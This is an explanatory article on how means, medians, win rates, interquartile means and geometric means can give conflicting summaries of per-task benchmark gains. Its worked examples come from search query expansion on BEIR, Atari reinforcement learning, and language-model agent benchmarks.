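# Means, medians and win rates in reports of benchmark gains on unseen tasks

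## How a few tasks can hide or create an average gain

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests on which researchers compare systems under the same conditions. Many machine learning benchmarks contain several tasks, each usually a dataset with its own score. Researchers who propose a new method run both it and an existing system (the baseline) on every task, then subtract the baseline's score from the new method's. The difference is the per-task gain, which is negative when the new method does worse. A benchmark with twelve tasks gives twelve gains, but a paper's abstract usually has room for one number, and researchers disagree about which number it should be. For the same twelve gains, one standard summary can make a method appear to do nothing, while another makes it appear to help on nearly every task.

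The choice between mean, median and win rate matters most on held-out tasks, which played no part in building, tuning or selecting the method. Good results on them support a transfer claim, the claim that the method's gain will also appear on tasks it was not built on. Anyone who adopts a method for their own data relies on a transfer claim, since the benchmark almost certainly did not contain that data.

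Search engine research offers a well-documented case. In *BEIR*, Thakur, Reimers and colleagues (2021) assembled 18 English datasets covering nine kinds of search, including answering financial questions and finding scientific papers that bear on a claim. The benchmark is meant for "zero-shot" testing, which *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) defines as evaluation on tasks and domains "without any training data or supervision signals". This is a slightly weaker condition than held-out, because a team that trains nothing on a dataset can still use it to select a method, by trying ten versions there and keeping the best. The usual baseline is BM25, an older formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query. Thakur and colleagues found BM25 hard to beat. Some neural systems scored well below it, and no approach was consistently best across all the datasets.

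They also scored every dataset with the same measure, nDCG@10, to make results comparable. This measure gives credit for each relevant document in the first ten results, with less credit for lower positions. When documents are labeled only as relevant or not relevant, *LaPraDoR* (2022) sets the credit at position i to 1/log₂(i+1). Dividing the total by the highest total possible for that query gives a score between 0 and 1, and a dataset's score is the mean over its queries.

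One point here means 0.01. SciFact, a BEIR dataset, has 300 test queries with about one relevant document each. A query with a single relevant document scores 1 if that document comes first, 0.63 if it comes second, and 0 if it falls outside the top ten. SciFact's average would therefore rise by roughly 2.4 points if twenty queries had their document move from second place to first, and fall by 8 points if twenty-four had theirs drop from first place out of the top ten.

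The datasets vary widely in their number of test queries. One on COVID-19 research has 50, and one of duplicate questions from the site Quora has 10,000. Each normally counts as one task in the average, so a single COVID-19 query carries 200 times the weight of a single Quora query.

### Query expansion and query drift

People often search with words that the documents they want do not contain. For example, someone types "heart attack" when the best paper uses only "myocardial infarction". Zhu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) call this gap vocabulary mismatch in *Large Language Models for Information Retrieval*. Query expansion tries to close it by adding words or generated text to the query before searching. In pseudo-relevance feedback, an older and still common form, the search engine runs the original query, assumes without checking that the first few results are relevant, adds characteristic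 words from them to the query and searches again.

A textbook page, *Pseudo relevance feedback* (2008), uses a query about copper mines to illustrate the danger of query drift, in which the rewritten query moves away from what the user wanted. Suppose the first few results all concern mines in Chile. The system adds "Chile" to "copper" and "mines" in the query because these documents have that word in common. The second search then favours documents on Chile, including some with nothing about copper, and may rank a good report on a mine in Zambia lower.

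Newer methods use a language model to generate extra keywords, or a short passage that would answer the query, and add them to the query. The added text can pull the search off topic even when the first search went well. In *When do Generative Query and Document Expansions Fail?*, Weller, Lo and colleagues (2023) give the example of a question about using bitcoins as collateral, to which the model added the phrase "Home Equity Line of Credit". A document that did not answer the question then ranked above one that did. In *When More Reformulations Hurt*, V, Rathee and Anand (2026) tracked the share of relevant documents that a method using multiple rewrites brought into the first hundred results. The share rose with the first few rewrites, then declined as further ones pulled in irrelevant material.

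Expansion therefore does well on average but badly on some queries. Collins-Thompson, in *Estimating Robust Query Models with Convex Optimization*, describes the older algorithms as often improving average accuracy but being unstable, with poor worst cases on individual queries. These queries may be concentrated in a few datasets, where they can affect the scores more visibly than if they were spread evenly. Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, identify two kinds of query that cause trouble, unfamiliar and ambiguous ones, and a specialised dataset may consist largely of one kind. *Automatic In-Domain Exemplar Construction and LLM-Based Refinement of Multi-LLM Expansions* (2026) reports that a classic feedback method often had lower early precision on SciFact and on DBPedia, a dataset of searches for entities in Wikipedia,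 and attributes this to drift.

### Twelve tasks and three summaries

Suppose, then, that a team has built a new expansion method and tests it on twelve held-out search tasks, with the same search engine without expansion as the baseline. The numbers are invented. In nDCG@10 points, from best to worst, the gains are:

+2.4, +2.1, +1.9, +1.8, +1.6, +1.5, +1.3, +1.1, +0.9, +0.6, −6.0, −8.0

The ten positive gains add up to 15.2 points and the two losses to −14.0, which leaves a total of 1.2. Dividing by the 12 tasks gives a mean gain of +0.10 points. Judged by this mean alone, the method is hardly worth installing.

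The median gain is the middle value when the gains are in order. With twelve gains, the median is by convention the mean of the sixth and seventh, here +1.5 and +1.3. That gives +1.4, fourteen times the mean of all twelve.

The win rate is the share of tasks on which the new method beats the baseline. It wins on 10 of 12, or 83%.

All three figures are correct. The gap between them comes entirely from the last two tasks, which are outliers because their losses are far larger than any of the gains. Without them, the mean of the other ten tasks is 15.2 divided by 10, or +1.52, which is close to the median, so the two tasks lower the mean by 1.42 points. This doesn't justify dropping them from a report, because if the losses are real, they are part of the method's effect.

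The median and the win rate have the opposite weakness, in that neither shows whether the worst loss was mild or severe. If the worst loss were −50 instead of −8.0, the mean would fall to −3.4, but the median would stay at +1.4 and the win rate at 83%.

An outlying task can just as easily inflate a method's mean gain. With the last loss back at −8.0, raising the best gain from +2.4 to +38.4 increases the sum from 1.2 to 37.2 and the mean to +3.10, which is more than the method gained on any of the other eleven tasks. A gain that large might occur if the baseline were nearly useless on that one dataset. The median and the win rate again do not change.

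| Version of the example | Mean gain | Median gain | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve tasks | +0.10 | +1.4 | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Without the two failures | +1.52 | +1.55 | 10 of 10 (100%) |
| Worst loss changed to −50 | −3.40 | +1.4 | 10 of 12 (83%) |
| Best gain changed to +38.4 | +3.10 | +1.4 | 10 of 12 (83%) |

### The same arithmetic in published results

The choice of summary often makes little difference. *ADORE* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) presents a query expansion method that has a language model judge the retrieved documents and uses the judgements to revise the query. Its headline result is an average improvement of 24.5% over BM25 on BEIR. BM25 averages 0.445 across the five BEIR datasets in the paper's table, so the average gain is 10.9 points. The gains on individual datasets range from 7.6 to 17.9 points, with a median of 8.9, and the method beats BM25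 on all five, so the median and win rate support the same conclusion as the mean.

The mean, median and win rate also agree on a loss in the same table. RM3, a standard form of query expansion by pseudo-relevance feedback, changed BM25's scores by −3.3 points on SciFact, −0.2 on the COVID-19 dataset, −4.4 on financial questions, −1.0 on DBPedia and +3.1 on news. The mean change is −1.2 points, the median is −1.0, and RM3 improved the score on only one of the five datasets.

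The mean gain always equals the difference between the two systems' mean scores, but the median gain need not equal the difference between their median scores. Over these five datasets, BM25's median score is 0.395 and that of BM25 with RM3 is 0.426, a difference of 3.1 points in favour of RM3, although the median of the per-task gains is −1.0. Both medians happen to be the score on news, the one dataset where RM3 helped, so comparing them ignores the losses on the other four. Reports should use "median gain" only for the median of the per-task gains.

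In one example from outside search, the summaries disagree. Qin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch*, gave AI agents a series of small machine-learning projects, by default with 30 minutes for each. One copy of the agent kept its files and conversation from project to project, while the baseline copy started afresh each time. The gain is the first copy's final score, on a scale of 0 to 100, minus the baseline's. The comparison covers 32 tasks in nine families, and the overall figures weight each family equally.

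For the model Kimi K3, the mean gain was +0.4, the median +2.0 and the win rate 62%, which closely matches the invented example. In one family, where the agent has to recover an equation from noisy data, the average change was −10.9, while the mean over the other eight families was +1.8. That family has four tasks, with a median of −1.0 and one win. The four changes add up to −43.6, and the middle two account for only −2.0 of that. Since the best of the four was a win, the worst must have been a loss of more than 41 points, and that one task accounts for most of the drop in the overall mean from +1.8 to +0.4.

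The same family had the reverse effect for Sonnet 4.6, which gained 41.2 points there. Its overall mean was +7.6 and its median was +1.3. Without that family, the mean is +3.4. Qin and colleagues describe Kimi K3's result as near zero and Sonnet 4.6 as the only one of their five agents with a substantial gain in final performance. Both descriptions reflect the means. Kimi K3 has the higher median, while Sonnet 4.6 has a slightly higher win rate, at 66.7% to 62.0%.

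In the equation family, one agent's result also creates the whole average gain. The average changes for the five agents were +41.2, +1.3, −2.9, −2.9 and −10.9, which give a mean of +5.2 and a median of −2.9. A reader who saw only the mean would conclude that memory helped, although it made three of the five agents worse at finding equations.

Qin and colleagues print the mean, the median and the win rate side by side, so readers can see that they conflict. There are several views on which figure to rely on. One is to keep the mean, because it is the only one of the three that reflects the full size of every gain and loss. Another is to use the median or a similar measure, such as the interquartile mean, so that one or two unusual tasks cannot determine the result. Some prefer to count wins, which avoids adding up points from tasks whose scales may not be comparable. Others would weigh losses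 more than gains, because breaking a search that used to work is worse than failing to improve it. Some would show the result for every task and let readers judge.

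## The case for the arithmetic mean

People who adopt a new method want to know how much it will help on their own task. If that task is like a random draw from the population the tested tasks came from, its expected gain is the population's mean gain. The mean gain on the tested tasks is an unbiased estimate of that figure, so over many samples it is neither too high nor too low on average.

At the odds in the twelve-task example, a new user has a five in six chance of gaining about 1.52 points and a one in six chance of losing about 7.0. The expected gain is 5/6 × 1.52 − 1/6 × 7.0, or +0.10. The median of +1.4 is a fair guide to what will probably happen, but it doesn't reflect how large the possible loss is.

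*Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I* (2024) describes the general approach to evaluating search systems as taking the expected value of a measure over the queries a system will receive. The mean gain applies the same approach to tasks.

An unbiased estimate can still be imprecise. The twelve gains have a standard deviation of 3.4 points, so the standard error of their mean (roughly, how much it would typically vary between samples of twelve tasks) is about 1.0 point. A true mean of +1 point would fit these results about as well as a true mean of −1.

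Multiplying the mean gain by the number of tasks also gives the total gain. A company that uses the method on all twelve tasks gains 1.2 points in total, which is twelve times the mean of 0.1. Multiplying the median of 1.4 by twelve would overstate that total as 16.8 points.

Health economists prefer the mean for the same reason, even though a few very expensive patients distort their data. Suppose nine patients cost £1,000 each and a tenth costs £41,000. The hospital must pay £50,000, ten times the mean of £5,000, but a budget based on the median of £1,000 would set aside £10,000. *Review of Statistical Methods for Analysing Healthcare Resources and Costs* reports wide agreement that policy makers need the population mean. *The Economic Costs of Childhood Disability* also says that decision makers budget with the mean, but recommends reporting the median as well.

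The comparison with hospitals is imperfect because a hospital pays every bill from one budget, whereas a lawyer whose searches got 8 points worse doesn't benefit when a financial analyst's searches get 2 points better. The total matters most to someone responsible for all the tasks, such as a company choosing one search method for twelve internal collections.

That company would also care how bad the worst failure was, and of the three measures only the mean reflects this. If the loss of 8.0 points were a loss of 40, the total would fall from +1.2 to −30.8, but the median and win rate would stay the same. Leaderboard designers face the same choice, and HELM, a benchmark suite for language models, has moved from mean win rate to mean score. The mean counts a 40-point loss as five times as bad as an 8-point loss, though some people would weigh losses more heavily than that.

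### Whether a point is worth the same everywhere

Letting a gain on one task offset a loss on another assumes that a point is worth the same on both. Search researchers have argued for years about whether it is valid to average scores over queries, which requires a narrower version of the same assumption.

The argument depends on measuring with an interval scale, on which equal differences in the numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured. Temperature is the usual example, since a rise from 10 to 20 °C is the same size as a rise from 20 to 30 °C. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) defines an interval scale by the conversions it allows, which are multiplying by a positive constant and adding a constant, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A statement is "meaningful", in the technical sense, if no allowed conversion can change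 whether it is true. "Paris had a lower mean temperature than Rome" is meaningful in this sense. An ordinal scale records only order, so it allows any conversion that preserves order, some of which can reverse a comparison of means.

Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021), in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation*, take the strict view that scores can be averaged only if the values on their scale are equally spaced. Most search measures don't meet this requirement. One of their examples uses reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. On two queries, system A finds that document in positions 1 and 4, and system B finds it in position 2 both times. A has the better mean reciprocal rank, 0.625 to 0.5, but B has the better mean position, 2 to A's 2.5.

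The gain in nDCG@10 from moving a document up one place also depends on its rank. For a query with one relevant document, moving it from second place to first adds 37 points, while moving it from tenth to ninth adds about 1.

Ferrante and colleagues also object that the scale changes from query to query. Recall, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, can only be 0 or 1 when there is one relevant document, but 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 when there are three. They compare averaging such scores to averaging the weights of objects on different planets. The objection also applies to nDCG, which divides by the best possible total for each query.

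Ferrante and colleagues' remedy is to list every score a measure can produce for a results page of a given length, then replace each score with its place in that list. They tried this on three collections of 50 queries each, with between 72 and 129 search systems per collection, and checked how much the order of the systems changed. For nDCG at a cutoff of ten, the correlation (Kendall's tau) between the old and new orders was about 0.95 on all three collections, so roughly one pair of systems in 40 swapped places. For reciprocal rank it was between 0.82 and 0.88. Decisions about which systems differed significantly were less stable, with a reported change of 25% averaged over all the measures and tests.

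The nDCG result is fairly reassuring, though researchers can overstate it. *Supporting Evidence-Based Medicine by Finding Both Relevant and Significant Works* (2024) defends its use of nDCG@10 by citing Ferrante and colleagues as having shown that nDCG comes closest to an interval scale. But in Ferrante and colleagues' tables, precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) is exactly an interval scale when every results list has the same length, and nDCG comes closest only among measures that adjust for the number of relevant documents.

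Moffat (2023), in *Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data*, argues against restricting the mean to interval scales. Moffat imagines a university that pays its four grades of professor $700, $750, $850 and $1,000 a week. Two professors earn $700, three earn $750, one earns $850 and two earn $1,000, and most people would readily say that the average salary is $812.50. Yet the four salary levels are unevenly spaced, so the restriction forbids the calculation. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022), in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"*, had already accepted this, writing that the salaries are not an interval scale and that nobody can compute their mean. They hold that an interval scale is equally spaced by definition, and that a good reason for choosing certain numbers does not change what kind of scale they form.

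Moffat argues that averaging search scores is like averaging professors' salaries, because only the numbers are averaged, not the results pages or the professors. A score of zero also means that the page was useless, so ratios of scores make sense as well as differences. Moffat does require researchers to defend the measure's user model, which is its account of how much a searcher benefits from each possible page. Reciprocal rank, for example, suits searchers who value a relevant document in first place twice as much as one in second. When only the top three results count, the strict side's conversion would raise the second-place score from 1/2 to 2/3, so the measure would describe searchers with different preferences.

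The dispute has affected peer review. Moffat reports that in November 2022 the organisers of ECIR, a conference on search research, asked senior reviewers to check papers against guidelines that cast doubt on averaging reciprocal rank.

Moffat's argument about spacing is the stronger one. The salary example shows that an average can still be meaningful when the gaps between possible values are uneven, provided the unit is worth the same throughout. But unlike a dollar, a point of nDCG is not a unit everyone already agrees on, so its use has to be justified for each task. Someone checking a scientific claim may need one good paper, while someone reviewing COVID-19 research may need dozens, so a single user model may not suit both.

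One practical check is whether the conclusion still holds after a change of scale, an idea that Ferrante and colleagues quote from an earlier paper by Robertson. In the twelve-task example, the losses would outweigh the gains if a point were worth 9% more on the two failed tasks than on the other ten. Nobody knows the relative value of a point that precisely, so we cannot tell from a mean of +0.10 whether the method does more good than harm. ADORE, by contrast, beat BM25 on all five datasets in its table, so its mean gain would stay positive however much a point was worth on each.

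The median gain only partly avoids the problem of comparing gains across tasks, because ordering the gains assumes that +2.4 on one task is a greater improvement than +2.1 on another.

### How much each task should count

A weighted mean multiplies each task's gain by a chosen weight and adds the results, with weights that sum to 1. Two common alternatives to equal weights are each task's share of the test queries and its share of the searches a particular user expects to run.

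The choice of weights can determine whether a method appears to help. Suppose a method gains 5 points on BEIR's 50-query COVID-19 dataset and loses 1 point on the 10,000-query Quora dataset. With equal weights, the mean is +2.0. Weighted by number of queries, it is −0.97, because nearly all the queries are Quora's. For a medical library that expects 90% of its searches to resemble the COVID-19 queries and the rest to resemble Quora's, the mean is +4.4.

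A published comparison shows a similar reversal. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, present a system that turns a short description of a task into a "skill", a page of written instructions for a language model. They tested five models on trivia questions (SearchQA), reading comprehension (SQuAD), competition mathematics (AIME) and spreadsheet editing (SpreadsheetBench), with direct prompting as the baseline. One point here is one percentage point of test items. Their scores give these gains for two of the models:

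| | Test items | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SearchQA | 1,400 | −1.8 | +2.9 |
| SQuAD | 1,000 | +37.7 | +20.1 |
| AIME | 120 | +4.1 | +33.6 |
| SpreadsheetBench | 280 | −2.8 | −0.3 |
| Mean, equal weight per task | | +9.3 | +14.1 |
| Mean, equal weight per item | | +12.5 | +10.0 |

GPT-5.5 benefits more from the skills than Claude Haiku 4.5 when each task has equal weight, but less when each item has equal weight. Much of the difference comes from the mathematics test, whose 120 problems account for 60% of GPT-5.5's total gain in the equal-task average and 14% in the equal-item average.

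Scores on large test sets are less noisy, which is one reason to weight tasks by their number of items. But the size of a test set mostly reflects how many examples its builders could collect, and is weak evidence of how often anyone will need the task. Equal weighting is also arbitrary. If the builders of a twelve-task benchmark had split one dataset into three, its subject would count for 3/14 of the average instead of 1/12.

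The expected-value argument most directly supports weighting tasks by use, because this estimates the gain on the searches a particular user will run. A paper's authors can't know every reader's mix of tasks, so equal weighting is a reasonable default for a general claim. Readers who know their own mix can recalculate the mean if the paper prints the per-task gains.

### Averages of percentage gains

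Many papers report gains as percentages of the baseline score. Averaging these percentages over tasks gives the most influence to the tasks where the baseline did worst.

If a method raises the score on one task from 0.02 to 0.06, a gain of 4 points or 200%, and lowers the score on another from 0.60 to 0.54, a loss of 6 points or 10%, the mean change is −1.0 points but the mean percentage change is +95%. If the baseline on the first task had been 0.01 and the method had still added 4 points, the mean percentage change would have been +195%. The percentage change is undefined when the baseline is zero.

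It is safer to average the scores first and then calculate the percentage change. The two baselines average 31 points and the new scores average 30, a fall of 3.2%, which at least has the same sign as the mean change in points. ADORE's headline figure of 24.5% is also a percentage change between average scores.

The Prompt2Skill results show how much the mean gain in points can differ from the mean percentage gain. Across 19 pairs of a model and a benchmark, the mean gain over direct prompting is 10.8 points and the mean percentage gain is 36.1%. The abstract gives the 10.8 as a percentage and the conclusion gives 36.1%, so a reader could easily think the results conflict. Over ready-made skills from public collections, the mean percentage gain is 83.0%, more than twice as high, but the mean gain in points is only slightly larger, at 12.0.

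Most of the 83.0% comes from one pair. The small model Llama-3.2-1B answered 4.8% of the SQuAD questions correctly with a ready-made skill and 49.2% with a Prompt2Skill skill. That 925% improvement contributes 49 of the 83 percentage points. The average over the other 18 pairs is about 36%. Ni and colleagues warn in an appendix that a pair with a small baseline can contribute a large relative change.

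Percentages are harder to avoid when tasks have different units. In *1GC-7RC*, Kampa, Deuser and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents seven machine learning problems, each with a basic training program to improve within a time limit. Some problems used accuracy, where higher is better, and others used an error measure, where lower is better. They divided each improvement by the baseline score and averaged the seven results. They used an agent's mean score over five runs because they wanted to measure its typical performance rather than its luckiest attempt.

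Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest overall score, 0.302. Nearly half of it came from image classification, where the agent raised accuracy from 34.3% to 69.0%, an improvement of 101%. On a task that predicts forest type from map data, it raised accuracy from 80.6% to 97.0%, which counts as a 20% improvement. The forest gain is the larger of the two when measured as a reduction in error, at 85% compared with 53% for image classification.

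This choice can change which agent ranks higher. In the published ranking, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leads GPT-5.5 by 0.293 to 0.287. If gains on the three accuracy tasks were measured as reductions in error instead, GPT-5.5 would lead by 0.387 to 0.378 from the same results. A geometric mean of error ratios would treat a halving and a doubling of the error as equal and opposite, but tasks with errors close to zero could still dominate it.

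## The case for the median and other robust summaries

As the twelve-task example showed, one extreme loss can drag down the mean gain while leaving the median unchanged. Statisticians measure this resistance with the breakdown point, which is the share of the data that can take arbitrary values before the summary can too. The mean's breakdown point is zero, because a single bad value is enough however many good ones there are. The median's is just under one half. With twelve tasks, the median stays within the range of the other seven gains when five are corrupted, but six corrupted gains can move it anywhere.

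A gain that looks corrupted might come from a mislabelled dataset or a crashed program, but it might also reflect a real failure of the method, and the median does not distinguish between these cases.

Robust summaries can also be more precise. Suppose the twelve tasks are independent random draws from a population of tasks. The interval from the third-worst gain to the third-best, here +0.6 to +1.9, contains the population's median about 96% of the time. It misses only when two or fewer of the twelve tasks fall on one side of that median, which is as likely as getting two or fewer heads, or two or fewer tails, in twelve coin tosses. A rough 95% interval for the population's mean is much wider, from about −2 to +2. The twelve results are therefore good evidence that the method helps on most tasks of this kind, but almost no evidence about whether it helps on average.

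### Trimmed means and the interquartile mean

A trimmed mean drops the same share of values from the top and bottom of the range and averages the rest. That share is zero for the ordinary mean and nearly half for the median. The interquartile mean (IQM) drops a quarter of the values from each end, which gives it a breakdown point of 25%.

With twelve tasks, the IQM drops a quarter of the gains from each end, which removes the three best (+2.4, +2.1 and +1.9) and the three worst (+0.6, −6.0 and −8.0). The remaining six add up to 8.2, so the IQM is +1.37, close to the median. When the number of tasks doesn't divide by four, *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark of hardware-specific code written by language models, gives the tasks at the boundary a fractional weight. With ten tasks, this means dropping two from each end, counting the next task at each end at half weight and dividing the total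 by five.

The IQM averages the middle six of the twelve gains and the median only the middle two, so the IQM falls sooner as more tasks fail. If the tasks with gains of +0.9 and +0.6 had instead lost 5 points each, a third of the tasks would have failed. The mean would be −0.86 and the IQM +0.38, but the median would still be +1.4.

### Why Atari researchers replaced the mean

The IQM owes its present popularity to reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from rewards. A standard test there is a set of old Atari video games. Their scoring systems have nothing in common, so researchers usually convert each result to a human-normalised score:

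(agent's score − random play's score) / (human's score − random play's score)

In human-normalized scoring, random play scores 0 and the reference human scores 1, or 100%. Scores have no upper limit, and they can be enormous in a game where the human barely beats random play, because the denominator is the gap between those two raw scores. Percentage gains over a weak baseline can be inflated in the same way, since the baseline is the denominator.

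Researchers noticed early how much one game could affect an average. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which introduced the benchmark, compared five learning agents using several kinds of normalisation. Under one of these, an agent named LSH had a far higher average score than the rest, entirely because of the game Zaxxon. Medians became common for this reason, and *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) called the median "more relevant" because games where agents score above human level affect the mean so much.

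The median had its own blind spot, which Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, made plain. They compared their agent with an earlier one, MuZero, on 57 games:

| | MuZero | Agent57 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 5,662% | 4,766% |
| Median score | 2,382% | 1,933% |
| 5th percentile | 0.03% | 117% |
| Mean with each score capped at 100% | 89.9% | 100% |
| Games above the human score | 51 | 57 |

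MuZero leads on both the mean and the median. But it failed to learn some games at all, including Venture, where it did no better than random play. The median would have been the same if MuZero had scored 200% on Venture.

### The Atari 100k study

The most influential criticism of the median concerned its reliability. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) studied Atari 100k, a 26-game version of the benchmark in which an agent gets only two to three hours of play. Training involves a lot of chance, so the same algorithm can get quite different scores on the same game from one run to the next. Yet most published results were based on three or five runs.

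Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on every game, which gave 2,600 scores per algorithm. They then repeatedly drew smaller random sets of these runs to see what a paper with only a few runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that published comparisons could easily rank algorithms in the wrong order. For example, DER was probably better than OTR, although the published figures ranked OTR higher.

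The sample median was also biased, so it was wrong on average as well as noisy. The usual procedure averages an algorithm's runs on each game and then takes the median of those averages. In an invented example, an agent always scores 0.1 on one game and 0.9 on another, and scores 0 or 0.4 with equal odds on a third. Its true averages are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, so its true median is 0.2. With one run per game, the sample median is 0.1 if the agent scores 0 on the third game and 0.4 if it scores 0.4, so the expected value is 0.25. With two runs per game the expected value is 0.225, and it approaches 0.2 as the number of runs increases. The sample mean is unbiased, since its expected value equals the true mean of 0.4 for any number of runs.

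For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's 0.08 average improvement over another algorithm, DrQ(ε). The size and direction of this bias depended on the algorithm, so it did not cancel out in comparisons.

More runs would help, but Agarwal and colleagues estimated that a median on Atari 100k needs about 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 suggested by a common rule of thumb. They also compared SPR with a copy whose scores they had raised by a fixed percentage. Using medians, they needed 25 runs to establish a 25% improvement and 100 runs to establish a 10% improvement. Few research groups have the computing resources for that many runs. The whole study took roughly 2,400 to 3,600 days of computing time on graphics processors.

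They proposed pooling every run on every game and taking the interquartile mean (IQM) of the scores. With 26 games and ten runs each, there are 260 scores, and the IQM is the average of the middle 130. Because so many scores contribute, chance in any one run affects the result less. Increasing the number of runs from three to 100 shifted SPR's expected median by 0.05, but its expected IQM by only 0.006. Detecting a given improvement also took far fewer runs with the IQM.

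They recommended reporting the IQM with a confidence interval from a stratified bootstrap. This procedure redraws the runs at random within each game, allowing repeats, recalculates the IQM, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. They found the procedure dependable with as few as ten runs. They also recommended reporting other summaries alongside the IQM, including performance profiles, which plot the whole distribution of scores. They considered it an open question which single figure is best.

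This argument has an important limit for transfer claims, because the bootstrap above redraws runs but keeps the games fixed. Its narrow intervals show how the result might change if someone retrained the agents on the same games. When Agarwal and colleagues also redrew the games, on the larger Atari benchmark, the intervals became much wider. A search comparison usually has one score per dataset, and BM25 returns the same results every time, so the uncertainty comes mostly from which datasets the benchmark contains, and pooling runs does not reduce it.

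### How researchers use the IQM in 2026

The IQM is now routine in reinforcement learning. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports it alongside the median, the mean and the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which scores fall short of a target such as human level. *ANCHOR* (2026), on adapting agents trained from recorded data, reports an IQM of 0.993 for final success over six tasks, against 0.944 for the strongest baseline. It warns that the aggregate does not establish a significant difference on any particular task.

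The practice has also spread. *TRACER* (2026) uses the IQM to compare how many tokens (units of text) language-model agents consume. KernelGenBench defines the median, the IQM and the geometric mean for its speed-up ratios, but uses the geometric mean in all its main tables.

Papers that use the interquartile mean (IQM) can still misstate it. *GIRL* (Hiremath, 2026), which compared agents on 18 control tasks with ten runs each, defines the IQM as 4/N times the sum of the middle half of N scores. The middle half contains N/2 scores, so the factor should be 2/N. Applied to the twelve gains, the printed formula gives +2.73, which is larger than any of them. The error is probably only in the text, since Hiremath follows the evaluation framework that Agarwal and colleagues published.

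### Geometric means and fev-bench

The geometric mean of n ratios is the nth root of their product, or the exponential of the average of their logarithms. It suits error ratios, which divide the new method's error on each task by the baseline's. If the error halves on one task and doubles on another, the geometric mean is 1, indicating no overall change, whereas the arithmetic mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1.25.

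The geometric mean is less sensitive to large ratios than the arithmetic mean, because taking logarithms shrinks them. Its breakdown point is still zero, because one ratio near zero can dominate it. A common remedy is clipping, which replaces any value beyond a chosen limit with that limit.

Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) introduce *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, such as predicting electricity demand or shop sales. For each task, they divide the model's error by that of a baseline, Seasonal Naive, which repeats the values from the previous season. They clip these ratios to between 0.01 and 100 and take their geometric mean. The skill score is 1 minus this mean, so a score of 0.40 means that the model's typical error is 40% below the baseline's.

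Clipping error ratios at 100 limits how much one task can affect the average. Suppose a model's error is 10% below the baseline's on 99 tasks and 100 times the baseline's on the last. The arithmetic mean of the ratios is 1.89, which makes the model look much worse than the baseline. The geometric mean is 0.94, which gives a skill score of about 6%. Without the failure the skill score would be 10%, so the failure lowers the score but the model still beats the baseline. Because of the clipping, an error a million times the baseline's would lower the score by the same amount.

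The benchmark's second figure is the average win rate, the chance that a model has a lower error than another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. The two figures agree on the leader, a model named Chronos-2, but they can disagree lower down. For probabilistic forecasts, three models come out in exactly opposite orders:

| Model | Average win rate | Skill score |
|---|---|---|
| FlowState | 73.3% | 39.9% |
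| Toto-1.0 | 72.4% | 40.8% |
| TabPFN-TS | 69.7% | 41.5% |

TabPFN-TS wins less often, but its errors relative to the baseline are smaller on average.

To check whether such differences are stable, Shchur and colleagues bootstrap over tasks. They draw 100 tasks at random with replacement, recalculate every pairwise comparison between models, and repeat this 1,000 times. Chronos-2 keeps a clear lead. The intervals for the next two models, TiRex and TimesFM-2.5, overlap heavily, so either could come second under a different mix of tasks. Resampling tasks tests a claim about transfer more directly than resampling runs, but it covers only the kinds of task already in the benchmark.

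One scoring rule favours unreliable models. A model that crashes on a task is given the baseline's error, a ratio of 1, so a crash is penalised less than a forecast with twice the baseline's error. Only two of the twelve models in the main results crashed, but one of them crashed on four tasks.

### The median gain and the gap between two medians

Reinforcement learning papers usually summarise each method's scores first and then compare the summaries. With medians, this can reverse the result, as three invented tasks show:

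| | Baseline | New method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 20 | 45 | +25 |
| Task B | 40 | 38 | −2 |
| Task C | 60 | 58 | −2 |
| Mean | 40 | 47 | +7 |
| Median | 40 | 45 | −2 |

The gap between the two medians is +5, but the median gain is −2. The baseline's median comes from task B and the new method's from task A, so their difference compares scores on two different tasks. The same happened with RM3 on the five BEIR datasets.

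The IQM has this problem too. In Hiremath's comparison over eight tasks, GIRL has an IQM of 0.81 and an older agent, DreamerV3, has 0.67. The gap of 0.14 may not be the IQM of the per-task gains, because trimming can remove different tasks for each agent. Summarising the agents separately is partly excusable in reinforcement learning, where runs of one algorithm don't pair naturally with runs of another, but a researcher can still average the runs on each task and subtract. In search, both systems answer the same queries on the same datasets, so the gains are already paired, and summarising the systems separately discards that pairing.

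### When the outlying tasks are failures

On Atari, the scores that distorted the mean were mostly very high ones. On the larger benchmark, two of the agents that Agarwal and colleagues examined had normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond, which by itself adds about 0.9 to a mean over 55 games. Researchers who switched to a robust summary usually had to report a smaller number for their own method, which gave the practice some credibility.

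In the twelve-task example, switching from the mean to the IQM benefits the author by raising the reported gain from +0.10 to +1.37. The IQM drops the three best tasks, which contribute +6.4 points to the total, and the three worst, which contribute −13.4, so trimming removes more loss than gain. The same formula that guards against flattering results can therefore also produce them.

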